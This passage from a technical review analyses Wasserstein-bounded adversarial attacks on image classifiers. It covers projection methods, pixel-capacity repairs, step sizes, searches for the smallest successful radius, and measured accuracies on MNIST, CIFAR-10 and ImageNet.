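Away and pairwise steps would be harder to transfer because they require a record of earlier solutions and their weights. Under an ℓ1 budget, each solution is just one position and a sign, but a local transport plan for an ImageNet photograph takes about 15 megabytes, so 40 of them would take about 600 megabytes per image. The usual theory of away steps also assumes that each solution is a corner of the allowed set, whereas softmin plans lie in its interior.

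The extreme sparsity would not carry over directly to Wasserstein budgets either, because a single transport plan can move mass from many pixels at once, whereas each step under an ℓ1 budget can change at most one additional value. Korotkova and Katrutsa also propose adapting the step sizes during the attack. This too is untested for Wasserstein budgets. Wu and colleagues used the fixed weights 2/(t + 1) throughout and suggest that tuning them might make the attack stronger.

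## Keeping pixel values valid without losing brightness

The constraints on a transport plan fix how much mass leaves each pixel and cap the total transport cost, but they do not limit how much mass arrives at any one pixel. An attack can therefore move mass from several neighbours to a pixel that is already white, pushing its value above the maximum of 1. Values cannot fall below 0 because every entry of the plan is non-negative. Images of digits are especially prone to overflow because their strokes contain many white pixels.

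### Why clipping fails

An ℓp attack clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. The original value x_j lies in that range, so clipping the perturbed value z_j never moves it farther from x_j. The ℓp norm of the perturbation therefore cannot grow, and the clipped image stays inside the ball.

In a Wasserstein attack, clipping pixel values to the valid range deletes mass, meaning total brightness. For example, suppose a row of twelve pixels has 0.5 in the first pixel, 1 in the second, 0.5 in the twelfth and 0 elsewhere. The attacker moves the 0.5 from pixel 1 to pixel 2, which is a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 after dividing by the total mass. Pixel 2 now holds 1.5, and clipping cuts it to 1. The row has lost a quarter of its mass, so its Wasserstein distance from the original row is undefined, because that distance requires equal masses.

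Scaling both rows to a mass of 1 makes the distance defined again, but also changes it. The three pixels held shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in the original row, and hold 0, 2/3 and 1/3 in the clipped one. The optimal plan still moves a quarter of the mass by one pixel, but it must also move a twelfth of the mass ten pixels to the far end, which raises the distance from 0.25 to about 1.08. Scaling up in effect spreads the deleted mass over the whole image, including pixels far from where the attacker put it. The distance can also fall: if the image is just two neighbouring white pixels and the attacker moves 0.2 from one to the other, clipping and rescaling reduce the distance from 0.1 to 0.056.

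Wong and colleagues' code still clipped the pixel values. Stronger attacks end near the edge of the Wasserstein ball, and Hu and colleagues found that clipping left the resulting images over budget by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases. At a stated radius of 0.1, a 50% overshoot means a true distance of 0.15.

The weak 2019 attack rarely went over budget because it left so much of the budget unused. If an image lies at distance d before clipping, and clipping deletes a share q of its mass, the distance after rescaling is at most d + qD, where D is the average distance from the deleted mass to the mass that remains. For projected Sinkhorn on 100 MNIST digits at radius 0.5, Wu and colleagues measured an average d of 0.11 and a q of at most 3.6%. At those values, clipping could push a typical digit over budget only if D exceeded about 10 pixels, more than a third of the image's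 width.

### A ceiling inside projected Sinkhorn

Hu and colleagues removed the need for clipping by adding the limit to the projection itself. Projected Sinkhorn works on images scaled to a mass of 1, so a pixel value of 1 becomes r = 1/M, where M is the original total mass. (Their text prints the mass of w in place of M, but the final rescaling uses M.) The projection becomes

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² + γ Σ Π_ij log Π_ij

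under the earlier constraints and z_j ≤ r for every j.

Each ceiling gets its own dual variable φ_j ≥ 0, which is zero unless pixel j is full. With the same division by γ as before, the Lagrangian gains the term Σ φ_j (z_j − r), and setting its derivative with respect to z_j to zero gives

z_j = w_j − γ(β_j + φ_j).

The formula for the plan does not change, and neither do the updates for the rows and the transport price. The column update now has to find β_j and φ_j together. With s_j = Σ_i exp(α_i − λC_ij − 1) as before, it works as follows:

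1. Assume that pixel j is full, so that column j of the plan must sum to r. This gives β_j = log r − log s_j and φ_j = (w_j − r)/γ − β_j.
2. If φ_j is at least zero, keep both values. If it is negative, the pixel is not full, so set φ_j to zero and compute β_j from the old formula with the Lambert W function.

A full pixel has a known target, r, so its update is the ordinary Sinkhorn rescaling of a column. The pseudocode that Hu and colleagues printed never uses this update, because it sets negative values of φ_j to zero before testing whether φ_j is negative. Instead, it alternates between updating β_j and φ_j, which raises the same dual objective one variable at a time and would probably need more iterations.

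The iteration only approaches a valid image, so Hu and colleagues allow 1% tolerances on budget and mass in attacks. For adversarial training, where a slightly invalid image does less harm, they loosened both thresholds to 0.1 to save time. Their released script for CIFAR-10, *attack_cifar_baseline.py*, turns on both the new projection and clipping by default, presumably to remove any small remaining excess.

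The extra constraint slows convergence. Hu and colleagues recovered most of the lost time by starting each projection from the previous one's final dual variables instead of from fixed values. Successive projections in an attack share an original image and differ by one gradient step, so the old variables are usually close to the new solution. The table gives the time to attack the whole MNIST test set on one GPU and the average radius needed to fool a standard classifier.

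| Projection | Minutes | Average radius |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with clipping | 34 | 0.443 |
| With the ceiling | 78 | 0.460 |
| With the ceiling and reused variables | 38 | 0.460 |

The ceiling raised the average radius by only 4%, so this attack had gained little from invalid pixels. With a stronger gradient step, it still took 38 minutes. The time also depends on the model. Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020) report about 27 minutes for an attack on Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST classifier in *improved_wasserstein*, the notes to the released code. The new projection keeps the entropy term, so it still pulls towards the original image.

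### A limit on what each pixel receives

Wu and colleagues apply their repair to the transport plan. Let G now be the plan with which the attack ends. The repair looks for the nearest plan that also keeps every column sum at or below 1:

minimise ½ Σ (Π_ij − G_ij)² over all Π ≥ 0,

subject to Σ_j Π_ij = x_i for every i, Σ_i Π_ij ≤ 1 for every j, and Σ Π_ij C_ij ≤ δ.

They call this capacity-constrained projection. A solution always exists, because the plan that leaves all mass in place satisfies every constraint.

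The dual problem has the transport price λ for the budget and a separate charge μ_j ≥ 0 for each pixel's capacity. For fixed values of these, the terms to minimise are

½ Σ (Π_ij − G_ij)² + λ(Σ Π_ij C_ij − δ) + Σ_j μ_j (Σ_i Π_ij − 1).

Completing the square shows that the best plan is the projection of the table with entries G_ij − λC_ij − μ_j onto the row constraints. The rows are again independent, so the sorting routine from dual projection solves each one. Subtracting μ_j lowers every entry in column j, which tends to reduce both the mass pixel j receives from other pixels and the mass it keeps.

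The derivative of the dual function with respect to μ_j is Σ_i Π_ij − 1, the amount by which pixel j overflows. The algorithm therefore raises the charge on pixels that are too full and lowers it, though never below zero, on pixels with room to spare. It alternates between two searches:

1. With the charges fixed, find λ by halving an interval, as in dual projection.
2. With λ fixed, take 10 or 20 gradient steps on the charges, using Nesterov acceleration, which carries over part of the previous step's movement.

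Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values x = (0.8, 0.6), the transport cost between them is 1, and the budget is 0.6. The attack has moved 0.6 from the first pixel to the second, so the rows of G are (0.2, 0.6) and (0, 0.6), and the image is (0.2, 1.2). Setting μ₂ = 0.2 changes the rows to (0.3, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5). The image becomes (0.4, 1), and its total mass is still 1.4. The plan's transport cost is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is within the budget.

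The repaired image is at Wasserstein distance 0.4 from the original, but its plan has a transport cost of 0.6, because the charge moved 0.1 of the second pixel's own mass back to the first, against the main flow. The repair can therefore waste budget as well as reduce the amount of mass moved.

Gradient ascent on the charges converges slowly. Wu reports that a few hundred alternations satisfy the pixel limit to about the third decimal place. If each of 300 alternations takes 15 halvings and 10 gradient steps, the repair projects the full set of rows 7,500 times, compared with 15 times for one dual projection. The gradient steps also need column sums, which are awkward to compute when local plans are stored compactly. Wu and colleagues therefore run the repair only once, after the attack. They had no efficient version of the repair for projected Sinkhorn, so they let that attack ignore the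 limit in their comparisons, which may slightly overstate its strength.

The base class in *wasserstein_attack.py* leaves the post-processing repair off by default, so anyone who reuses the code has to turn it on. The class checks for negative entries and checks the row sums and transport cost, each with a tolerance of 0.0001, but it doesn't check for pixels above 1.

### The check on 100 digits

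Wu and colleagues included repaired attacks in their test on 100 MNIST digits at radius 0.5 to see whether the repair produces valid images. The distances in the table are averages, and the other two columns give the worst value in the batch.

| Attack | Distance | Brightest pixel | Mass above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual projection | 0.493 | 4.12 | 15.8% |
| Dual projection, repaired | 0.445 | 1.00003 | 0.00003% |
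| Frank–Wolfe | 0.428 | 3.96 | 10.4% |
| Frank–Wolfe, repaired | 0.399 | 1.00002 | 0.00003% |

Before the repair, the attacks gave a single pixel up to four times the permitted brightness. Afterwards, the remaining excess was so small that clipping it would change the Wasserstein distance by less than 0.00002, even if the clipped brightness had to cross the whole image. All the images stayed within the Wasserstein radius.

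The average distance fell by about 10% for dual projection and 7% for Frank–Wolfe. Some of this loss is unavoidable because a pixel at maximum brightness cannot take more mass, and some may come from opposing flows like those in the two-pixel example. The check shows that the repaired images are valid but does not measure how well they still fool a classifier. Many of them no longer fooled one of the models.

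### When accuracy rises with the radius

That model was Wong and colleagues' MNIST classifier, which they had trained on attacks made with projected Sinkhorn. It classifies 97.28% of unchanged test images correctly. Wu and colleagues attacked it at five radii and obtained these adversarial accuracies, in per cent:

| Attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
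| Frank–Wolfe, repaired | 4.8 | 21.6 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 39.6 |
| Dual projection, repaired | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under the repaired Frank–Wolfe attack, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 39.6% as the attacker's budget grew from a radius of 0.1 to 0.5. A classifier's true robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one and any adversarial example found at 0.1 is also valid at 0.5. The attack fooled the model on 95.2% of the images at 0.1, so true accuracy at every larger radius is at most 4.8%. On at least 34.8% of the test images, the attack failed at 0.5 even though it had succeeded at 0.1. Dual projection lowers the upper bound on true accuracy at 0.5 to 0.6%.

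The likely cause is that the attack and the repair solve different problems. Frank–Wolfe raises the loss while ignoring the pixel limit, and the repair then searches for the nearest valid plan, whatever its loss. A larger budget lets the attack move more mass onto a few pixels, so the repair has to change more of the plan and may remove the changes that fooled the classifier. Wu and colleagues similarly say that optimising better without the pixel limit need not give a good solution with it.

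This does not explain why dual projection remained effective after the repair on the same model, even though it had put more mass above the limit than Frank–Wolfe in the check on 100 digits. On another model, trained against Frank–Wolfe attacks, accuracy under the repaired Frank–Wolfe attack fell steadily as the radius grew, as expected. Wu and colleagues conclude only that the repair seems not to be "compatible" with Frank–Wolfe on the first model, and Wu's later thesis repeats the result without a remedy.

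Enforcing the pixel limit at every step, as Hu and colleagues do, would at least let the attack account for it, since each gradient would be computed at a valid image. A safeguard that needs less computation is to keep every adversarial example found at a smaller radius and count it at all larger ones. Accuracy then cannot rise with the radius, though the attack may still miss some adversarial examples entirely.

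Accuracy can also rise with the radius when no repair is applied. Under projected Sinkhorn with γ = 1/1,500, the same model's accuracy was 82.7% at radius 0.3 but 90.5% at 0.5. Numerical problems may be the cause, because at that γ the method failed outright on the standard MNIST model at radii of 0.4 and 0.5.

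## Step sizes and the search for the smallest radius

The strength of a Wasserstein PGD attack depends on the projection, the gradient step before each projection, and the method for choosing the radius. Wong and colleagues used the gradient step from ℓ∞ attacks and raised the radius in stages until the predicted label changed.

### The direction of the step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image z. Wong and colleagues used the sign step from ℓ∞ attacks:

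w = z + α sign(g).

Hu and colleagues replaced it with the ℓ2 step. To keep the comparison fair, they scaled this step so that its largest entry matched that of the sign step:

w = z + α g / max |g_j|.

The sign step suits an ℓ∞ ball, where each pixel has its own allowance and the attacker loses nothing by using all of it. In a Wasserstein ball, all pixels share one budget, so the attacker needs to know which moves increase the classifier's loss most, and the sign step discards that information.

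For example, take two pairs of neighbouring pixels, too far apart to exchange mass, with a quarter of the image's mass in each pixel. The gradient is (−1, 1) on the first pair and (−0.1, 0.1) on the second, the budget is 0.05 and α is 0.06. The sign step changes all four pixels by 0.06, so exact projection splits the budget evenly and moves 0.025 of mass within each pair. To first order, the loss rises by 0.055. The ℓ2 step changes each pixel in the first pair by 0.06 and each pixel in the second by only 0.006. Projection then uses the whole budget on the first pair, and the loss rises by 0.1. If the gradient stays the same, further sign steps do not increase the loss, because each one moves the same amount of mass in both pairs and projection restores the even split.

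### What each change contributes

Hu and colleagues tested the two changes on Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained models. They first enlarged the sign step, then also switched to the ℓ2 direction. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly. Its radii are multiplied by the number of pixels, so a listed radius of 100 is about 0.128 on MNIST and probably about 0.033 on CIFAR-10.

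| Attack | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 | 83 | 71 |
| MNIST, larger step | 100 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 88 | 69 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST, larger ℓ2 step | 100 | 90 | 85 | 68 | 39 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 80 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, larger step | 81 | 80 | 78 | 70 | 55 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
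| CIFAR-10, larger ℓ2 step | 76 | 68 | 58 | 35 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the larger step or the new direction matters more depends on the radius. On MNIST at radius 100, the larger step lowers accuracy by 6 points and the new direction by another 49. At 500, the larger step accounts for 71 points and the direction for 11. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where the step accounts for 27 points and the direction for 35 at radius 100, but the step accounts for the whole drop at 500. This fits the example with two pairs of pixels, where an attacker with a small budget gains most from using it on the right pixels, while the main difficulty with a large budget is using it at all.

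The model misclassifies nearly 3% of unchanged MNIST digits, so the 100% entries are not ordinary accuracies. The attack records the radius at which it finds each image misclassified, so a digit that was wrong from the start probably counts as correct at every radius below the first one tried. If so, the original attack started at a radius between 50 and 100 on the listed scale, and the others started between 5 and 10.

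The step sizes may also differ slightly. The script *attack_cifar_baseline.py* sets α to 0.06 for the ℓ2 step and 0.04 for a variant called "enhanced_linfinity", which is probably the larger sign step in the table. This difference is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because changing the ℓ2 step by similar amounts has little effect.

Hu and colleagues also attacked a standard MNIST classifier until every test digit was misclassified. The average radius needed was 0.443 with the original attack and 0.135 with the new step. The pixel ceiling had not lowered the average, so the new step accounts for the whole improvement.

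### Why larger steps help

A larger step offsets projected Sinkhorn's pull towards the original image. Wu and colleagues observed that with small steps the attack stays near the centre of the ball. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, sign steps of 0.01 and 0.001 barely lowered accuracy. Steps of 0.1 and 1 made progress, but the loss fluctuated strongly and stayed well below that of the other attacks.

A rough calculation shows why more iterations do not solve the problem. Suppose each step adds s to the distance from the original image, and each projection then multiplies the distance by a factor ρ below 1. The distance settles at

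sρ / (1 − ρ),

no matter how many steps the attack takes. In the test on two random images, projected Sinkhorn at γ = 1/1,000 pulled a point that should have stayed at distance 0.797 in to 0.356. That corresponds to ρ = 0.45 and a final distance of about 0.8s. The factor varies with the image and the radius, but the limit grows in proportion to the step.

The two groups measure the step in different units. Wong's step of 0.1 is a change in pixel brightness, while Hu's 0.06 is a share of the image's total mass. For a digit with a total mass of 100, Hu's step can change a pixel by 6, which is sixty times Wong's step and six times the full brightness range. The projection then brings the image back within the limits.

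Hu and colleagues tried four step sizes against their own adversarially trained models. On MNIST at a listed radius of 400, accuracy was 49% with a step of 0.02, 42% with 0.04, and 41% with both 0.06 and 0.08. Attack time rose from 1.8 to 3.0 hours because the projection needs more iterations after a larger step. On CIFAR-10, the step size changed accuracy by at most 2 points, while attack time rose from 3.7 to 5.0 hours. Steps above 0.08 caused numerical problems.

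In this test on CIFAR-10, accuracy with a step of 0.06 was 43% at every listed radius from 200 to 1,600. An eightfold increase in budget should let an attack fool at least a few more images, so either the attack had stalled or the run had ended before reaching the larger radii. In both cases, the 43% does not show that the model is robust at a radius of 1,600.

At small radii, a large step is wasteful. If the budget lets at most 1% of the mass move by one pixel, a step that changes a single pixel by 6% of the mass asks for far more than the projection can allow, and convergence slows down. Hu and colleagues therefore set the step to

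min(ε/2, 0.06).

The step is half the radius up to ε = 0.12 and stays at 0.06 beyond that.

With an accurate projection, the step no longer has to overcome an inward pull, so its size only needs to balance speed against overshooting. Using dual projection, Wu and colleagues obtained the highest loss on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a step of 0.01. Steps of 0.1 and 1 made the loss noisy, and 0.001 was too slow.

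The choice of step also complicates the comparison between the projections. Wu and colleagues kept the sign step for projected Sinkhorn but used the rescaled gradient with dual projection, so their attack results reflect a different step direction as well as a better projection. Hu's ablation suggests that direction alone can matter a great deal. The test on two random images avoids this problem because it measured the projection without any attack.

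### Raising the radius in stages

Wong and colleagues searched for the smallest successful radius by starting low and raising it while the attack ran. On MNIST, they started at 0.3 and multiplied the radius by 1.1 every ten steps, reaching about 2 after 200 steps. On CIFAR-10, they started at 0.001 and multiplied by 1.17, reaching 0.53 after 400 steps. This also implies an increase every ten steps, since 0.001 × 1.17⁴⁰ ≈ 0.53.

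After each increase in the radius, the attack continues from the current image. When the classifier misclassifies an image, the attack on that image stops and records the current radius, so the measured accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows.

The recorded radius is an upper bound on the smallest radius at which an adversarial example exists, and it can be loose. The attack may miss an example at a smaller radius. Even if it never missed, the grid alone could make the recorded radius up to 17% too high on CIFAR-10 and up to 10% too high on MNIST.

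The starting radius matters more on MNIST, where Wong's schedule begins at 0.3 and no smaller radius can appear in the results. With Hu's step, the average radius on a standard classifier was 0.135. Because radii are positive, at most 45% of them can be 0.3 or more with that average, so at least 55% of the digits need a radius below 0.3.

Projected Sinkhorn often leaves much of the budget unused, so the adversarial image's true Wasserstein distance from the original can be a tighter upper bound on the smallest radius than the budget is. Finding this distance takes little extra computation, since it requires solving only one linear program per image after the attack.

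The result also depends on how many steps the attack has taken by the time it reaches a given radius. Hu's CIFAR-10 script runs for 400 steps, starting at a radius of 0.001 and changing it after every step. The script calls the increase a factor and sets it to 0.001, but it must add this value, since multiplying by it would shrink the radius. The sample run in Hu and colleagues' released instructions has a radius of 0.005 at the fifth step, which is consistent with addition.

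Hu's schedule therefore reaches 0.005 after five gradient steps, whereas Wong's takes 110 steps before passing that value. Five steps may be too few to find an existing adversarial example, so accuracies from Hu's schedule at the smallest radii are probably too high. At larger radii, Hu's grid is much finer than Wong's, with successive radii only 0.25% apart near the end.

The same difference may affect the ablation. If Hu and colleagues reran the original CIFAR-10 attack with their script, it took one step per radius instead of ten. The accuracy inferred from their table is 80% to 82% at radius 0.1, whereas Wong and colleagues reported 76% for their adversarially trained model. The faster schedule could therefore explain part of the original attack's apparent weakness.

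Averaging the recorded radii requires a rule for images on which the attack fails. According to the instructions, these images get an infinite radius, but the CIFAR-10 script records −1 and includes it in its running average. Each failure then lowers the average and makes the attack look stronger. This does not affect the figure of 0.135, because that attack fooled the classifier on every digit. A median that counts failures as infinite avoids the problem, as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

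### Bisection

Bisection, which dual projection uses to find the Lagrange multiplier on the transport constraint, can also find the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. It starts with one radius at which the attack fails and one at which it succeeds. The CIFAR-10 range spans a factor of 534, so the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, which halves the interval on a logarithmic scale. Five trials reduce the interval to a factor of 1.22, and a sixth reduces it to 534^(1/64), or about 1.10, which is finer than Wong's 1.17.

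Suppose that the attack succeeds on some image at every radius from 0.0068 upwards and fails below it:

| Trial | Radius | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0231 | succeeds | 0.0010 to 0.0231 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | fails | 0.0048 to 0.0231 |
| 3 | 0.0105 | succeeds | 0.0048 to 0.0105 |
| 4 | 0.0071 | succeeds | 0.0048 to 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.0058 | fails | 0.0058 to 0.0071 |
| 6 | 0.0065 | fails | 0.0065 to 0.0071 |

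Wong's schedule would record 0.0077, the fourteenth radius on its grid, after 131 to 140 gradient steps. Bisection can take more steps because each trial is a complete attack. Six trials of 100 steps take 600 steps, more than Wong's maximum of 400. The advantage of bisection is that every radius tested gets the same number of steps from the same starting point, so the result does not depend on how long the attack spent at smaller radii.

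Bisection assumes that an attack that succeeds at one radius also succeeds at every larger one. Adversarial examples that exist at one radius do exist at every larger one, but an imperfect attack, such as the repaired Frank–Wolfe attack, may not find them. If the attack fails at 0.0231 in the example above, bisection discards every smaller radius and returns a value more than three times too high. Raising the radius in small stages makes this error less likely because the small radii are tried first.

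If the search continues in the wrong part of the interval, its upper bound on the smallest radius is looser but still valid, as long as it returns an actual adversarial example. The search can also use the true distance of each example it finds. If an attack at radius 0.0231 finds an adversarial image at distance 0.009, the upper end of the interval can drop to 0.009.

### Adjusting the radius at every step

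Minimum-norm attacks for ℓp budgets avoid separate trials by changing the radius during a single run. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) introduced an influential example, FMN, which builds on an earlier ℓ2 attack called DDN. FMN works for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and for ℓ0, the number of changed values. Pintor and colleagues did not test a Wasserstein version, so the replacements proposed here are untested analysis.

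FMN uses the margin L, the classifier's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. L is negative when the image is misclassified. Each iteration first updates the radius:

1. If the attack has not yet found an adversarial example, it sets ε = ‖δ‖_p + L/‖∇L‖_q. Here ‖∇L‖_q is the dual norm of the gradient, the fastest rate at which L can fall per unit of ℓp size. For the ℓ∞ norm, it is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The formula gives the radius at which the label would flip if L were linear.
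2. If the attack found an example earlier but the current image is classified correctly, it raises ε by a small percentage.
3. If the current image is misclassified, it lowers ε by the same percentage, and never leaves it above the size of the best example so far.

The attack then takes a gradient step, projects the result onto the ball of radius ε and clips the pixels. The percentage and the step size both shrink during the run, so the image moves back and forth across the decision boundary by smaller and smaller amounts.

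The radius update needs two quantities that have explicit formulas under an ℓp norm. One is the size of the current perturbation. Computing it exactly under a Wasserstein budget requires solving a linear program, but an attack that searches over transport plans can use the transport cost of its current plan as an upper bound.

The other quantity is the dual norm. Let h_j be the derivative of L with respect to pixel j. Moving a unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j lowers L by h_i − h_j and costs C_ij, so the fastest possible fall per unit of transport cost is

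max (h_i − h_j)/C_ij,

over all pixels i that hold mass and all other pixels j. With a 5×5 window, this takes at most 24 comparisons per pixel.

This rate gives too small a radius when the best pixel runs out of mass. Suppose L is 0.5 and all moves are between neighbours, so moving one unit of mass costs 1. The best move lowers L by 2 per unit of cost, but only 0.1 units of mass are available for it. The next-best moves lower L by 1 per unit of cost. The simple formula gives a cost of 0.5/2 = 0.25. But the best move can lower L by only 0.2, at a cost of 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 costs 0.3, for a total of 0.4.

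The Frank–Wolfe attack adjusts the transport penalty λ until the plan uses a known budget. A Wasserstein version of FMN could get a better estimate by adjusting λ until the predicted fall in L equals the current margin, then using the plan's transport cost as the estimate. This would take about as long as one Frank–Wolfe step.

FMN's projection is a simple calculation for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and a fast algorithm exists for ℓ1. Dual projection could replace it for Wasserstein budgets, since it accepts a different budget at every step, but it would dominate the running time. Pintor and colleagues ran FMN for 1,000 steps in their tests. With 15 bisections per projection, a run of that length would test 15,000 values of the dual variable per image.

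A Frank–Wolfe step could replace the projection, but it would need a correction when the radius falls. If the current plan's transport cost exceeds the new budget, mixing it with an allowed plan may not bring it within the budget, but scaling back all the movements by the same fraction can. For example, if the transport cost is 0.5 and the new budget is 0.4, the attack can keep 80% of every movement and leave the rest of the mass where it started, which lowers the transport cost to exactly 0.4. The image becomes a mixture of 80% of the attacked image and 20% of the original, so its pixels stay valid if both images had valid pixels.

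Both versions would have to drop clipping, because it deletes mass. Instead, the attack would need to limit the mass each pixel receives, and enforce that limit often enough that the search adjusts the radius based on valid images.

### Searching around an existing attack

HORNET (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) needs much less adaptation because it uses the fixed-budget attack as is. It is designed for attackers who cannot see the target model's gradients. They create an adversarial example on their own model, test whether it also fools the target, and adjust the radius based on the result.

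The search doubles the radius until an example fools the target, then halves the interval between the last failure and the first success. For the image with a threshold of 0.0068, and with the same model as source and target, it would fail at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, succeed at 0.008, fail at 0.006 and succeed at 0.007. The search again takes six trials, ends with an interval of 0.006 to 0.007, and needs no upper limit in advance.

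Jiaping Wu and colleagues combined HORNET with 41 attack implementations for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. The search itself uses a norm only to check whether a new adversarial perturbation is smaller than the best one so far, and it contains no projection or dual norm. A Wasserstein version would run dual projection or Frank–Wolfe as the inner attack and compare examples by Wasserstein distance.

The published pseudocode would need two small changes. It rounds each midpoint down to a whole number, which would turn a Wasserstein radius of 0.006 into zero. It also raises the lower end of the interval when an example succeeds but is no closer to the original image than the best so far. Wasserstein attacks do not always use their whole budget, so a smaller radius can produce a slightly more distant example, and the search would then treat a success as a failure. Lowering the upper end after every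 success would avoid this. HORNET also assumes, as bisection does, that an attack that succeeds at one radius will succeed at every larger one, and an example that fools its source model may not fool the target.

### Adjusting a price instead of a radius

σ-zero, from Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, looks for the smallest number of changed values and has no radius at all. That number jumps by 1 whenever a value changes, so it has no useful gradient. σ-zero replaces it with the smooth sum

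Σ δ_j² / (δ_j² + σ),

where σ is 0.001. Each term is close to 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of values, plus a loss that is zero once the image is misclassified. It then concentrates on shrinking the perturbation until the label flips back.

The smooth sum tends to leave many tiny changes, so after each step the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image is misclassified and lowers it otherwise. This threshold has the same role as the radius in FMN.

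A Wasserstein version would not need a smooth approximation, because transport cost is already linear in the plan. The transport price λ could replace the threshold. The attacker would maximise

ℓ(z, y) − λ Σ Π_ij C_ij,

raising λ while the image is misclassified and lowering it otherwise. With a gradient step of size η, each update projects the rows of the table with entries G_ij − ηλC_ij onto their required totals. This is a single pass of the sorting routine from dual projection, without the 15 halvings. The routine also sets small movements to exactly zero, so no separate threshold is necessary.

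The ℓ0 results give some reason to design the search around the budget this way. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Cinà and colleagues found a median of 11 changed values with σ-zero and 26 with FMN, at similar running times. Under a Wasserstein budget, the main risk is that the weight λ on transport cost does not determine a radius. A network's loss is not concave, so a small change in λ can make the transport cost jump, and the attack may miss the smallest successful radius. Recording the lowest-cost transport plan that fools the classifier would keep the result valid, but a fixed-budget attack just below that cost would be a sensible final check.

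## Measured strength of the attacks

Wong and colleagues made the first measurements in 2019, when they attacked three CIFAR-10 networks with projected Sinkhorn. At a radius of 0.1, the accuracy of a standard residual network fell from 94.7% to 3%. A network with proven robustness to small ℓ∞ changes classified only 66% of unchanged images correctly, but 61% under attack. The third network, which Wong and colleagues had trained on Wasserstein adversarial examples, kept an accuracy of 76% under attack.

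The 3% figure is firm evidence of vulnerability, provided the images were valid, because each successful attack produced an actual adversarial example. The 61% and 76% figures are only upper bounds on true accuracy under attack, and they may be far too high if the attack was weak.

On MNIST, the original attack needed much larger radii. Wu and colleagues reran it with Wong's settings on Wong's standard digit classifier, which gets 98.9% of unchanged digits right. Accuracy was 96.5% at a radius of 0.1, 78.0% at 0.3 and 40.1% at 0.5. On Wong's adversarially trained network, accuracy was 86.5% at 0.5. Interpolating between the figures Hu and colleagues published for the same attack gives a similar result, about 86%.

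### Attacks on undefended networks

Wu and colleagues compared projected Sinkhorn, dual projection and Frank–Wolfe at five radii on each of three data sets. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used Wong's standard networks. For ImageNet they used ResNet-50 and the first 100 validation images, 72 of which the network classifies correctly. They limited every attack to moving mass within a 5×5 window and measured the distance moved as a straight line in pixels.

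They ran projected Sinkhorn with several values of γ. The table gives the adversarial accuracy, in per cent, for the two values that worked on each data set: 1/1,000 and 1/1,500 on MNIST, 1/3,000 and 1/10,000 on CIFAR-10, and 1/100,000 and 1/200,000 on ImageNet. "Unrepaired" means the attack did not enforce the maximum pixel value of 1.

| Attack | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | MNIST 0.5 | CIFAR-10 0.001 | CIFAR-10 0.005 | ImageNet 0.001 | ImageNet 0.005 |
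|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 72 | 72 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, larger γ | 96.5 | 78.0 | 40.1 | 93.0 | 85.7 | 68.0 | 52.4 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, smaller γ | 95.2 | 58.2 | failed | 89.9 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| Dual projection | 63.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 3.4 | 9 | 7 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 67.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 33.5 | 3.7 | 10 | 7 |
| Dual projection, unrepaired | 42.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
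| Frank–Wolfe, unrepaired | 48.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 29.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, dual projection, the more accurate attack, reduces the standard network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005. This is nearly the same as the 3% that Wong and colleagues reported at 0.1, a radius 20 times larger. At 0.005, projected Sinkhorn lowers accuracy by only 9 points with Wong's γ and by 29 points with the best tuning.

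Projected Sinkhorn had the advantage of ignoring the pixel limit, but Wu and colleagues kept its step size at 0.1. A step of 1 lowered accuracy further on the first batch of images but caused numerical overflow on later batches. The projected Sinkhorn figures therefore describe the attack as Wong and colleagues ran it, with a better γ, rather than the strongest possible attack using an entropic projection.

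The pixel repair has the largest effect on MNIST. At a radius of 0.1, it raises accuracy under dual projection from 42.6% to 63.4%. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.005, it raises accuracy by about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, unrepaired dual projection fools the network on every image at every radius tested, and the repair restores the correct label for seven to nine of those images.

Of the 72 ImageNet images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, dual projection makes it misclassify 63 at a radius of 0.001, the smallest tested. The network is therefore fragile, but the results do not show the radius at which it starts to fail. With only 100 images, a measured accuracy of 7% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 3% to 14%, so the results also cannot show whether dual projection or Frank–Wolfe is the stronger attack.

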